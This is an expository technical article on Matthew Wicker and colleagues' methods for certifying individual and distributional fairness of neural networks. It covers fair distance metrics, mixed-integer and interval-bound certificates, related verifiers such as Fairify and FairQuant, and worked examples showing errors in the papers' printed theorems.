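# Matthew Wicker's work on certifying the individual and distributional fairness of neural networks

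## What is certified, and how to choose who counts as similar

A bank scores loan applications with a neural network. Two applicants differ only in sex and in features correlated with sex, such as occupation and weekly working hours. An individual fairness certificate is a mathematical proof that the network's scores for two such people cannot differ by more than a stated amount.

Matthew Wicker worked on robustness certification before fairness, proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. TU Delft's repository lists his work on such proofs, and a seminar notice, STAI CDT's *Proving the Robustness of Learning Algorithms* (2025), describes him as a lecturer at Imperial College London in February 2025. He co-wrote two papers that apply the idea to fairness. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) bounds the difference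 in scores for every possible pair of people. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) bounds the average difference over a population and over populations close to it.

### The condition

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined individual fairness as the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. Dwork and colleagues contrasted it with group fairness, which compares statistics between groups. One form of group fairness, statistical parity, requires that the people who get loans have the same demographic make-up as the population. A bank that would rather not serve a minority can satisfy parity by approving the minority applicants least likely to repay, while rejecting others who resemble its approved customers in every relevant respect. Dwork and colleagues also proved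 that individual fairness guarantees parity between two groups if and only if the groups lie close together under the chosen measure of similarity.

Their condition scales with distance: two people at distance 0.1 may receive outcome probabilities that differ by at most 0.1, two people at distance 0.3 by at most 0.3. Wicker's papers use a variant with two fixed thresholds, from John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*. A model f is individually fair under a distance d if

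for all x', x'' with d(x', x'') ≤ ε:  |f(x') − f(x'')| ≤ δ.

Here x' and x'' are two people's lists of features, and f gives a predicted quantity or, for a yes-or-no decision, a probability. The similarity threshold ε is the largest distance at which two people still count as similar, and δ is the output difference the condition tolerates. With δ = 0.05, similar applicants may score 0.60 and 0.65 but not 0.60 and 0.70. The largest difference that the model actually shows between similar people is its violation. (The 2023 paper swaps the two letters. Below, ε always stands for similarity and δ for output, in the 2023 results too.)

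The condition limits how much scores can differ between similar people, but a bank acts on decisions. If the bank lends to applicants who score above 0.5, two similar applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 satisfy the condition for a δ of 0.05, yet only one gets a loan. John and colleagues set a stricter rule for classifiers, under which similar people must receive the same decision. The condition also doesn't measure accuracy, so a network that gives everybody the same score has a violation of zero, however inaccurate it is.

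Robustness certification has almost the same form. An engineer fixes one input, such as a photograph, draws a small region around it, and computes limits on everything the network can output for inputs in that region. If the limits are tight enough, they show that no point in the region can change the answer, so nobody has to test the points one by one. The same technique works for fairness, with a set of inputs that lets sex vary over its full range while keeping unrelated features close. But the fairness condition above has no fixed input. Both x' and x'' vary over the whole input space, so, as Benussi and colleagues point out, an approximation of the network that holds only near one known applicant is useless for it. John and colleagues had handled this all-pairs problem for linear models and for kernel models, which score an input by comparing it with stored training examples. Benussi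 and colleagues extended it to neural networks using mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### How far a guarantee reaches

Let I(x) be the largest difference |f(x) − f(x'')| over all x'' within distance ε of x. A global certificate bounds I(x) for every x in the input space. A local certificate bounds I(x) for a single applicant. This guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover the next applicant, but it takes far less computation, so a bank could compute it while reviewing the application. A distributional certificate bounds the average of I(x) over a population, and the bound holds for any population within a shift budget γ of the observed one. The Wasserstein distance measures this shift as the least average movement needed to turn one distribution of people into another.

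A global bound implies the other two, because if no pair anywhere exceeds δ, then no individual and no average can. But it also covers people who will never exist, such as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small-business loan. A distributional bound limits only the average, so it can allow large individual violations. With a bound of 0.05, nineteen applicants in twenty could have no violation while the twentieth has a violation of 1, the largest possible for a probability.

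The exact violation is usually too hard to compute, whatever the scope. John and colleagues showed that the all-pairs problem is NP-hard even when f is a polynomial of degree two, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Researchers therefore bound the violation from above and below. An upper bound comes from a calculation that can only err by overestimating, such as interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each feature through the network, layer by layer. Only an upper bound is a certificate. A lower bound comes from searching for bad cases, usually by following the gradient, and the worst pair found proves that the violation is at least that large. If the search finds a difference of 0.10 and the upper bound is 0.30, the exact violation lies between the two. A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, however long it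 ran. An upper bound can also be uninformative. For example, two probabilities differ by at most 1 in every network, and a bound of that kind is called vacuous.

### Measuring similarity

Computing any of these bounds requires fixing d first. In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) prefer to call people at a small distance "comparable" rather than "similar", because they may differ considerably, for example in sex.

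The simplest choice is a weighted metric, (Σ θᵢ|x'ᵢ − x''ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with the weight θ of each sensitive feature set to zero. Two applicants who differ only in sex are then at distance zero. But this metric can still separate people who differ in a proxy for sex, such as occupation. In their experiments with it, Benussi and colleagues weight all the remaining features equally and use an ε of at most 0.25. Occupation enters such data as a set of yes-or-no features, so two people with different occupations differ by 1 on some of them. The two applicants at the bank, who differ in occupation as well as sex, would therefore count as dissimilar, and the certificate would not cover them. As a remedy, Wicker and colleagues describe weighting each remaining feature by 1/|ρ|, where ρ is its correlation with the sensitive one. A feature with correlation 0.5 then gets weight 2, and one with correlation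 0.05 gets weight 20.

That still handles features one at a time. Occupation, hours and marital status may each have only a weak link to sex and together nearly give it away. A Mahalanobis distance, √((x'−x'')ᵀS(x'−x'')), deals with combinations, because the matrix S sets a cost for movement in every direction of feature space and not just along each axis. Both of Wicker's papers take their S from SenSR (Sensitive Subspace Robustness), the training method of Yurochkin and colleagues. The construction has four steps:

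1. Train a simple classifier to predict the sensitive feature from the other features. For each possible value k it computes a score aₖᵀx + bₖ and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Keep the weight vectors aₖ. Each is the direction in which the score for value k rises fastest, so it serves as a sensitive direction. Stack these vectors as the columns of a matrix A.
3. Compute P, the matrix that projects any vector onto the space spanned by those columns, and set S = I − P. Applied to the difference between two people, S deletes the sensitive part and keeps the rest.
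4. Measure distance with this S.

Suppose there are two features and a single sensitive direction, (0.8, 0.6). Then S has the rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Two applicants whose features differ by (0.4, 0.3), which is along the sensitive direction, are at distance 0. Two applicants who differ by (0.3, −0.4), at right angles to it, are at distance 0.5, the same as under ordinary distance.

If a sensitive feature is continuous, such as the share of a district's residents who are Black, a linear regression replaces the classifier. With several sensitive features, one trains a model for each and stacks all the weight vectors. On census income data, Yurochkin and colleagues also add the sex and race axes themselves, so that changing the recorded value adds no distance either.

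Movement along a sensitive direction adds nothing to the measured distance between two people, however far it goes within the limits of the input space. This makes the fairness requirement strict. If weekly hours help to predict sex and also bear on whether someone can repay, part of a real difference in ability to repay is left out of the distance, and a small δ then forces the network to ignore it.

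Wicker and colleagues print the distance with S⁻¹ where the 2022 paper has S, and only the 2022 form fits the stated purpose. When S = I − P, S has no inverse because it maps every sensitive direction to zero. Adding a small number to its diagonal would make it invertible, but the inverse would then give the sensitive directions the most weight in the distance.

The last option is to pass both people through an embedding, a learned map φ, and measure a weighted or Mahalanobis distance between φ(x') and φ(x''). Benussi and colleagues tried a one-layer network of ten neurons for φ. An embedding can capture relations between features that a single matrix misses, but hardly anyone can tell from it who counts as similar.

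### When the distance is wrong, and how to learn a better one

The proof is valid even if the distance d is wrong. If S misses a proxy for sex, the certificate holds for the pairs that S puts close together but does not cover the pairs a court would want to compare. If S lets a feature that matters for repayment vary freely, the certificate requires equal scores for people who ought to get different ones. The statistical theory behind SenSR includes an error term for the gap between the metric in use and the true one, and more data cannot reduce that term unless the gap itself shrinks. The certificates for neural networks have no such term and take d as given.

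Dwork and colleagues described their framework as "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct. They expected a regulator to impose one, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, in public and open to revision. Nine years later, in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) still knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks, which they called the main barrier to adoption. They proposed two methods for learning metrics from data. FACE starts from groups of examples that people already regard as comparable, assumes that the variation within each group comes from sensitive attributes, and projects it out. EXPLORE fits a matrix to human yes-or-no judgements on whether two examples are comparable. FACE learns more from clean data than EXPLORE does, but it goes wrong when the members of a group also differ in relevant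 ways. Its error bound then includes a term 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of sensitive variation to relevant variation and noise. This term is 0.5 at a ratio of 3 and 0.1 at a ratio of 11, and collecting more examples does not reduce it.

People find it hard to put a number on how similar two applicants are, but easier to say whether applicant i is more similar to j or to k. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a Mahalanobis matrix using only answers to such triplet questions. To allow for mistakes, they assume that an expert picks k with probability exp(d²(i,j)) / (exp(d²(i,j)) + exp(d²(i,k))), so the two answers are equally likely when j and k are equally far from i, and the expert almost certainly picks k when j is much farther. The algorithm first estimates all pairwise distances roughly from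 the answers and uses them to derive a starting matrix. It then improves this matrix by gradient descent, which works reliably only when it starts near the true matrix. They prove that the error falls in proportion to e⁻ᵀ + 1/n, for T steps of descent and n people. In two tests on synthetic data and three on real data, they trained networks to be fair under the learned metric and then measured fairness under the true one. The two measurements differed by between 0.14% and 0.60%.

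The "true" metric in these tests was a random matrix, and a program generated the answers from it. The results therefore show that the method recovers a metric where one exists, but not whether loan officers' judgements follow any single matrix. Finding that out this way would take a great many answers, since the tests used half of all possible triplets, which is more than 400,000 for the 120 people in the synthetic data. The fairness measure was also an average found by search, so it doesn't provide an upper bound.

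In principle, though, a learned metric can be combined with a certificate. Suppose the learned matrix is within η of the true one in norm, and no two people are more than D apart in ordinary distance. A certificate under the learned metric with threshold √(ε² + ηD²) then covers every pair within ε under the true metric. The theorem of Olson and colleagues gives η only up to unknown constants, so a bank could not yet calculate this threshold.

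Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues object in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the similarity definition "outsources" the question of what is fair to the search for a metric, and that practitioners often use whichever metric is at hand without arguing for it. Their main concern is what makes a fairness notion individual. They answer that a small, fixed number of people must be enough to prove unfairness, regardless of who else is in the data. Two people are enough for similarity-based fairness, but statistical parity fails the test because adding or removing people can reverse the verdict.

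A global guarantee rules out every bad pair, meaning two similar applicants whom the model treats too differently. A distributional guarantee only bounds the average violation, so it can hold even when such a pair exists. Adding enough applicants with no violation brings the average below any positive δ without changing how the model treats the original pair. Each I(x) in the average measures the violation for one person, but the certified number describes a population. In that respect it resembles the group measures that individual fairness was meant to improve on.

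Ben-David and colleagues also want a fairness notion to identify who has been wronged. The quantity |f(x') − f(x'')| cannot do so, because it is the same whichever applicant has the lower score, and lowering the higher score closes the gap just as raising the lower one does. The researchers describe a group of similar people in which only one gets a favourable decision. Turning that person down too would satisfy the definition with the fewest changed decisions, without helping anyone.

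## Certifying every possible pair of people

To certify all pairs at once, Benussi and colleagues look for the worst one. They maximise |f(x') − f(x'')| over all x' and x'' in the input space with d(x', x'') ≤ ε, and call this maximum the global violation. The network and the distance are both nonlinear, so the researchers replace each with linear bounds that exclude no permitted pair. The maximum of the new problem is at least as large as the original maximum, so it is a certified upper bound on the global violation.

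### Turning the network into a linear program

The program contains two copies of the network with the same weights. One copy takes x' as input and the other takes x'', and both inputs are unknowns. A robustness check, which fixes one input, needs only one copy.

A neuron sums its weighted inputs and then applies an activation function, which is usually nonlinear. Benussi and colleagues first use interval propagation over the whole input space to find the range each sum can take. They then divide this range into M segments, on each of which the activation curve bends in only one direction. Where the curve bends upwards, the chord between the segment's ends lies above it and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it, and these positions are reversed where it bends downwards. The joined pieces form two broken lines that bound the curve from above and below, and the program lets the neuron's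 output take any value between them. A binary variable for each segment records whether the sum falls in it, and these variables make the program mixed-integer.

More segments give a tighter fit. Benussi and colleagues use M = 32 and report a largest error of about 10⁻⁵ for the sigmoid between −5 and 5, which is too low. A chord over a segment of width h misses the curve by up to about h²|σ''|/8, where σ'' is the curve's second derivative. With 32 equal segments, h is 0.3125 and |σ''| reaches 0.096, so the error is about 0.001. Their uneven spacing of the grid points can reduce this somewhat, but not a hundredfold. The certificate is still valid because the lines enclose the curve, but it is slightly looser than it would be with an error of 10⁻⁵.

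Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It already consists of two straight pieces, so encoding it adds no error. But a ReLU network that outputs a probability still ends in a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the final sum z, called the logit, into a number between 0 and 1. A robustness check can leave the sigmoid out, because a decision made at 0.5 changes exactly when the logit changes sign. Bounding the difference in scores requires including it, because equal gaps between logits can produce unequal gaps between probabilities. Logits of −0.35 and 0.35 give probabilities of 0.413 and 0.587, which differ by 0.173. Logits of 0.8 and 1.5 are also 0.7 apart, but their probabilities, 0.690 and 0.818, differ by only 0.128.

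The distance needs the same treatment. If the metric takes the largest difference in any single feature, the condition d ≤ ε is already a list of linear limits. A Mahalanobis distance instead confines the difference x' − x'' to an ellipsoid. Write S = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the cost of moving along each. The program then requires

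|Uᵀ(x' − x'')|ᵢ ≤ ε/√Λᵢᵢ  for every direction i.

This is a box in rotated coordinates that just contains the ellipsoid. When S = I − P, Λᵢᵢ is 0 for the sensitive directions, which therefore have no limit of their own, and 1 for the others, which each have a limit of ε. The corners of the box lie outside the ellipsoid, at distance 6ε when there are 36 non-sensitive directions. The certificate therefore also covers some pairs who don't count as similar, and it may be larger than necessary.

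A solver then maximises the difference between the two outputs by branch and bound. It starts by allowing the yes-or-no variables to take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program whose maximum is at least as high as the true maximum. The solver then splits the problem in two by fixing one variable at 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, solves both, and repeats. Any solution in which all the yes-or-no variables are 0 or 1 gives a lower limit on the true maximum, and the solver discards every branch whose upper limit is below it. The overall upper and lower limits converge on the true maximum, but a user can stop at any time and keep the current upper limit as a valid certificate.

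For a network with L layers of at most n neurons, the encoding grows as O(LMn). Finding U and Λ takes O(m³) operations for m features. Each step of the search solves a linear program in O((LMn)³) time, and the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If every neuron needs the full grid, two copies of a network with 64 hidden neurons already require about 8,000 extra variables, half of them binary.

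### An example with two features

Suppose a bank's model is f(x₁, x₂) = σ(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1), where x₁ is income and x₂ is a sensitive feature, both scaled between 0 and 1. The metric ignores x₂, and two people count as similar if their incomes differ by at most ε = 0.1.

The logits of two similar people can differ by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so the worst pair has logits of −0.35 and 0.35. The people at (0.325, 0) and (0.425, 1) have these logits, and their scores differ by 0.173. If the sensitive feature x₂ had to be the same for both people, the logits could differ by only 0.2 and the scores by 0.050. Most of the violation therefore comes from x₂.

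A local check could miss this. Among people similar to an applicant at (0.9, 0), the one treated most differently is at (1, 1), and the difference is only 0.128. If the straight lines are within 0.001 of the sigmoid everywhere, the mixed-integer program's maximum is between 0.173 and 0.175.

### Reading the solver's output

When the solver stops, it returns the best pair of people it has found and an upper limit on the program's maximum, which is the certificate. Running the real network on that pair gives an actual difference in scores. This difference is a lower bound on the violation if the two people are within ε of each other, but a pair from a corner of the box may not be. The solver also reports a lower limit on the program's maximum, which could exceed any difference in scores the real network produces.

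The paper's Theorem 1 is wrong as printed. It defines δ* as the network's output difference at the pair that maximizes the program's objective, and concludes that the network is fair for every δ ≥ δ*. But that pair may not be the worst for the network, so another pair could exceed δ*. In the proof, δ* is instead the program's maximum, and with that definition the theorem holds. The proof also includes the claim that every pair in the box is within distance ε. A certificate instead needs every pair within ε to be in the box, which is true.

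Another misprint could have affected the results. The full program in the paper gives the limits on the box as ε²/√Λᵢᵢ, but the derivation gives ε/√Λᵢᵢ. The version published at the IJCAI conference also has ε². At ε = 0.2, the printed box would be five times too small in each limited direction, and a solver using it would miss pairs that the certificate is supposed to cover. The README of the public code, *nn-cert-individual-fairness* by eliasbenussi, lists the solvers, CBC and Gurobi, but not the limits passed to them, so neither it nor the paper shows which formula the experiments used. The results for the weighted metric don't depend on the formula, but anyone relying on the Mahalanobis results should first check the limits in the code.

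### What the experiments found

Benussi and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Features | Sensitive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 45,222 | 40 | sex, race |
| Credit | default on payments | 30,000 | 144 | sex |
| German | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 58 | combined status and sex |
| Crime | rate of violent crime | 1,993 | 97 | four racial shares of the population |

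They trained networks with one to four layers and between 8 and 64 neurons per layer, after deleting the sensitive features. They then computed certificates for values of ε from 0.01 to 0.25, with a limit of 180 seconds for each. In a separate test at ε = 0.2, they varied the time limit. The bounds improved most in the first 200 seconds or so and then seemed to level off.

The bounds rose with ε, as they must when more pairs count as similar. The researchers write that the bound exceeded 0.5 for every model once ε reached 0.25, and that similar people could therefore get opposite decisions. If two people's scores differ by more than 0.5, one score must be above 0.5 and the other below it. But the certified figure is an upper bound, so a value above 0.5 shows only that the method could not rule out such a pair. The claim about every model also fits poorly with the paper's appendix, which lists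 bounds at ε = 0.2 of 0.848 on Adult, 0.230 on Credit and 0.090 on German for networks trained without the sensitive features. The German bound would have to rise more than fivefold between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 to exceed 0.5. The Adult figure does support the narrower conclusion that deleting sex and race can leave a network for which no useful guarantee is available.

The bounds fell as the networks got deeper, which was unexpected because research on adversarial robustness generally finds larger networks more fragile. Benussi and colleagues suggest that a deeper network without access to the sensitive features may depend less on the exact value of any one feature and more on combinations of them. They call for further work to test this explanation. The solver is probably not the cause, since larger programs are harder to solve and should produce looser bounds. But the bounds would also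 fall if the deeper networks gave everybody more similar scores, and the reported bounds are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### How large a network can be

In a further test on Crime, Benussi and colleagues certified six networks with two hidden layers each, the largest with 2,048 neurons per layer. With a three-minute time limit, the solver still gave non-vacuous bounds. The bounds increased with network size, which the researchers attribute mainly to the time limit, since the solver makes less progress on a larger program.

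A year later, Wicker and colleagues wrote that methods for global certification "only scale to models with a few dozen hidden neurons". In support, they cited a running time of up to 12 hours for a network with 32 hidden units, but that is the time to train a fair network, not to certify a finished one. Training is far slower because it repeatedly solves a smaller program of this kind for each training example. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, also criticise the 2022 method's scalability by citing a training time, nine hours for 100 neurons. The figure of a few dozen neurons fairly describes what the method can comfortably train but understates what it can certify, though the evidence for thousands of neurons comes from a single dataset and from bounds that loosened as the networks grew.

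### Certifying decisions instead of scores

Other researchers certify that similar people get the same decision, however much their scores differ. Khedr and Shoukry combine the two copies of the network into a single "product" network, which outputs 1 if the copies' decisions differ and 0 if they agree. An existing verifier for single networks can then either prove that the output is always 0 or find a pair for which it is 1. For ReLU networks, the method always reaches one of these results given enough time. Two people count as similar if every feature differs by no more than its own limit, so the method cannot give less weight to differences in certain combinations of features, as a Mahalanobis distance can.

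Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into one part for each combination of categorical features, such as occupation and marital status, and report the share of parts without a counterexample. Their main comparison uses networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. They also show that a global check can find counterexamples that local checks miss. One network trained on the Adult dataset passed every local check around its training examples, but only 57% of the parts passed the global check. The counterexamples lay far from the training data.

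In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) give the two copies to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Because they need only the decision, they drop the final sigmoid and search for two logits with opposite signs. On its own, the solver settled only one of 25 networks within 30 hours. To simplify the task, Fairify divides the input space into parts and removes the neurons that can never become active in a given part. If that isn't enough, it also removes neurons that hardly ever became active in simulations, and the result then applies to the reduced network. With these steps it settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, finding a counterexample in every case.

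Such a result can mean very little. If the weight on x₂ in the bank's model were 0.001 instead of 0.5, two people with x₁ = 0.4998 and opposite values of x₂ would have logits of −0.0004 and 0.0006. Only one would get a loan, although their scores differ by just 0.00025. Almost any dependence on a sensitive feature produces a counterexample somewhere along the decision boundary. But a network that never receives the sensitive feature passes the basic test automatically, because two people who differ only in that feature give it identical inputs. The networks behind the Mahalanobis bound of 0.848 on Adult would all pass. Biswas and Rajan also allow stricter queries, in which other features may differ slightly.

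*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024), which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the percentage of pairs certified. For each part of the input space, the method computes limits on the logit separately for each group, for example men and women who are otherwise identical. If both ranges lie on the same side of zero, everybody in that part gets the same decision as their counterpart. If the ranges lie on opposite sides, nobody does. Otherwise, the method splits the part in two and tries again. In a small hiring example with 30 pairs of applicants, the first attempt is inconclusive. After a split by interview score, the ranges for the high scorers are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both are positive, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%.

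They compared FairQuant with Fairify on 32 networks, with a time limit of 30 minutes. The following five show how much the results varied:

| Dataset | Input features | Hidden neurons | FairQuant: time | FairQuant: certified | Fairify: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 10 | 0.29 seconds | 99.65% | 99.00% |
| Adult | 13 | 10 | 11 seconds | 66.50% | 0.03% |
| Bank | 16 | 300 | 71 seconds | 87.03% | 3.72% |
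| Adult | 13 | 200 | 8 minutes | 24.79% | 0% |
| Compas | 6 | 10,000 | 101 seconds | 97.59% | 0% (out of memory) |

The number of neurons doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to certify. The network with 10,000 neurons had only six input features, so there was little input space to divide, and it took less time than the Adult network with 200 neurons. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks. Its percentages are shares of the input space, calculated as if every combination of features were equally common. A certified share of 97.59% therefore doesn't mean that 97.59% of actual defendants get the same decision as their counterparts. Kim and colleagues note that the calculation could use a realistic population instead.

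Research on global robustness addresses nearly the same all-pairs problem, but with an ordinary distance instead of a fair one. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) introduces TwoSafe, a tool that verifies networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could handle. The paper also offers a version of global robustness that ignores differing decisions made with low confidence, which would remove trivial counterexamples like the one with a weight of 0.001. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) verifies a form of global robustness with two thresholds, ε and δ, as in the fairness condition. To certify fairness, either method would need a distance that lets the sensitive features vary freely, which would greatly enlarge the set of pairs to check.

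## Certifying a population and its shifts

Wicker and colleagues call a global guarantee the "gold standard", but it requires the solver to search over implausible people too, such as a three-year-old billionaire, and each added feature increases their number. Their 2023 method therefore starts from n observed people and bounds the average fairness violation for them and for any population close to them.

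The set of nearby populations comes from SenSR, in which Yurochkin and colleagues imagine an auditor who shifts people, within a "moving budget", to places where the model performs badly. They average the model's loss, which compares its output with the correct label, so an inaccurate model fails even if it treats similar people alike. Wicker and colleagues instead average the individual violations I(x), which do not depend on accuracy.

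### A box around each person

The first step is a certificate for one person. The people similar to an applicant x form a region whose shape depends on the metric. Wicker and colleagues enclose it in a box that gives each feature its own lower and upper limit, and then pass the box through the network by interval bound propagation. If c is the centre of the box entering a layer and r its half-widths, the layer's sums have

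c' = Wc + b,  r' = |W|r,

where W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Applying the activation to c' − r' and c' + r' gives the limits for the next layer, because the usual activations never decrease. The cost is that of two forward passes, whereas the MILP search can take exponentially many steps.

The bank's model, f = σ(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1), gives an applicant at (0.325, 0.5) a score of 0.475. With ε = 0.1 and a metric that ignores x₂, the box runs from 0.225 to 0.425 in x₁ and from 0 to 1 in x₂. The logit has centre −0.1 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the score lies between 0.366 and 0.587. The certificate is the width of this interval, 0.221, while the true violation, the largest change from the applicant's own score, is only 0.112. Measuring from that score would remove the excess here, but the bound for a population needs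 the full width.

In larger networks, interval propagation adds its own error because it treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. For example, if two hidden neurons both equal x₁ and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But if x₁ can vary by 0.1 either way, interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

### An error in the printed box

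Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper gives the box as x ± ε√diag(S), where diag(S) is the diagonal of S. This formula is correct for the distance Wicker and colleagues print, which uses S⁻¹, but not for the intended distance, which uses S.

The mismatch makes the box narrowest along the sensitive direction, where it should be widest. In the bank's example, S has diagonal entries 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the printed box holds the sensitive feature fixed at 0.5. The score then ranges from 0.426 to 0.525, and the supposed certificate is 0.099, less than the true violation of 0.112. The same problem occurs with proxies. With the sensitive direction (0.8, 0.6) and ε = 0.1, the printed box allows the two features to vary by 0.06 and 0.08. Two applicants who differ by (0.4, 0.3) are at distance zero under the intended metric, yet each lies outside the other's box.

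Correcting the formula would make the box valid but often very large. People similar to x can lie far away along the sensitive direction, so a box with sides parallel to the axes must be wide in every feature that contributes to this direction. The rotated box from the 2022 method would be tighter. Interval propagation can handle it with almost no extra computation if one multiplies the first layer's weights by U, the matrix of rotated directions.

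The NeurIPS version has the same theorem and inverse as the preprint. The experiments may have used a different box from the one in the formulas, since the authors' public code may build it differently. The published bounds are certificates only if that code lets the sensitive directions vary, and anyone relying on them should check this first.

### From one person to a population

To cover a population, Wicker and colleagues let each observed person xᵢ move by some mᵢ and look for the moves that make the average violation largest:

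maximise (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ + mᵢ)  subject to  (1/n) Σ ‖mᵢ‖ᵖ ≤ γᵖ.

With p = 1, the constraint limits the average movement to γ, so one person may move a long way if the others stay where they are. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard even for a single person, so the researchers compute lower and upper bounds.

For the lower bound, they start from random moves within the budget and improve them by gradient ascent. Any moves within the budget give a valid lower bound, provided that the search for pairs inside the box keeps only those within ε of each other.

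For the upper bound, they leave the people in place and enlarge the boxes. If person i moves by φᵢ, anyone within ε of the new position is within ε + φᵢ of the old one. The moved person is inside the enlarged region too. Both scores therefore lie in the interval computed from the enlarged box, and its full width bounds their difference. Write gᵢ(φ) for the width at radius ε + φ. The upper bound is then

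maximise (1/n) Σ gᵢ(φᵢ)  subject to  (1/n) Σ φᵢᵖ ≤ γᵖ.

This problem has one unknown per person, where the original has one per person and feature.

Adding φᵢ to ε is valid only if the two are measured with compatible distances. The paper measures ε with the fair metric but writes the movement φᵢ as a Euclidean norm. The sum is still large enough when the distance uses S = I − P, because the fair distance between two people then never exceeds the Euclidean one. It can be too small for a weighted metric that gives some feature a weight of 20. Moving 0.05 along that feature covers a fair distance of 1, so a radius of 0.1 has to grow to 1.1, but the paper's sum would give only 0.15. Yurochkin and colleagues avoid this by measuring movement with the fair metric too, so movement along sensitive directions has zero distance.

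The result bounds only an average, so a few violations can still be very large. A bank could check for these by also reporting how many individual certificates exceed some limit, much as Kim and colleagues report the share of cases they can certify.

The n people are also only a sample. Wicker and colleagues give a lemma for the resulting error: with probability 1 − α it is at most τ if

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2τ²).

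For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this requires 738 people, and for an error of 0.01 it requires 18,445. With 1,000 people, the number used in most of the paper's experiments, the error can reach 0.043. The lemma relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent values, as in the case γ = 0. When γ is positive, the best radii depend on the whole sample, and the maximum for a sample is on average no higher than the maximum for the full population. The lemma then indicates how much the result varies between samples but does not bound the population's value.

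### Does the search find the maximum?

The upper bound is a certificate only if the search finds the global maximum. If the search stops at a lower peak, the bound may be too small. Wicker and colleagues argue that this cannot happen, apart from a bounded error, because the problem is quasi-convex. The test of their argument below is this reference's own analysis.

A function is quasi-convex if its value between two points never exceeds the larger of the values at those points. Each gᵢ is an increasing function of one variable, and Agrawal and Boyd (2019), in *Disciplined Quasiconvex Programming*, list such functions as quasi-convex. But their rules for combining quasi-convex functions do not include addition. Ararat, Bilir and Mastrogiacomo (2022), in *Decomposable sums and their implications on naturally quasiconvex risk measures*, explain why by citing a theorem of Debreu and Koopmans,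 under which a sum of non-constant functions of separate variables is quasi-convex only if all but at most one of them are convex. Each gᵢ eventually levels off because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, and an increasing function that levels off is not convex.

Quasi-convexity would not help anyway, because the certificate requires a maximum. The convergence result that the paper relies on, from Hu, Li and Yu's *Convergence Rates of Subgradient Methods for Quasi-convex Optimization Problems* (2019), is for minimising a quasi-convex function.

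A gradient search can stop below the true maximum, as an example with two people shows. Let p = 1 and γ = 1, so that they can move by 2 in total. For both, g rises linearly from 0 to 0.3 at φ = 1, stays flat until φ = 1.5, rises linearly to 0.9 at φ = 2 and is flat from there on. If each moves by 1, the average of g is 0.30. Shifting a little movement from one to the other lowers the average, because g falls for the first and stays the same for the second, so a gradient search that reaches this point stays there. Giving all the movement to one person yields (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, which is the true maximum.

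Wicker and colleagues offer numerical evidence that their search works in practice. For five networks on each of three census datasets, they compared its result with the best assignment on a grid of 500 radii per person, using 50 people and a γ of 0.05. The optimum averaged about 0.3, and they consider errors on the order of 0.01 acceptable. The 15 errors range from −0.033 to 0.113, with a median size of 0.019. In six cases the search ended below the grid's optimum, so its result was not an upper bound.

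In the other nine cases, the search ended above the grid's value. That is impossible if the grid gave the true optimum and the search stayed within its budget, so the benchmark is doubtful as well. The paper describes the grid as an exhaustive enumeration, but 500 choices for each of 50 people make about 10¹³⁵ combinations, too many to try.

A different formula gives a certificate without any search for a global maximum over all n radii. For every λ ≥ 0, the average violation is at most

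λγᵖ + (1/n) Σ max over φ of [gᵢ(φ) − λφᵖ].

λ acts as a penalty on movement. Any moves within the budget incur an average penalty of at most λγᵖ, so adding λγᵖ and subtracting each person's penalty cannot lower the total. Then choosing the best radius for each person, regardless of the budget, can only raise it. A badly chosen λ therefore makes the bound looser but never invalid. With λ = 0.45 in the example, staying put gives 0, moving by 1 gives 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, and moving by 2 gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Both maxima are therefore 0, and the bound is 0.45, which equals the true maximum.

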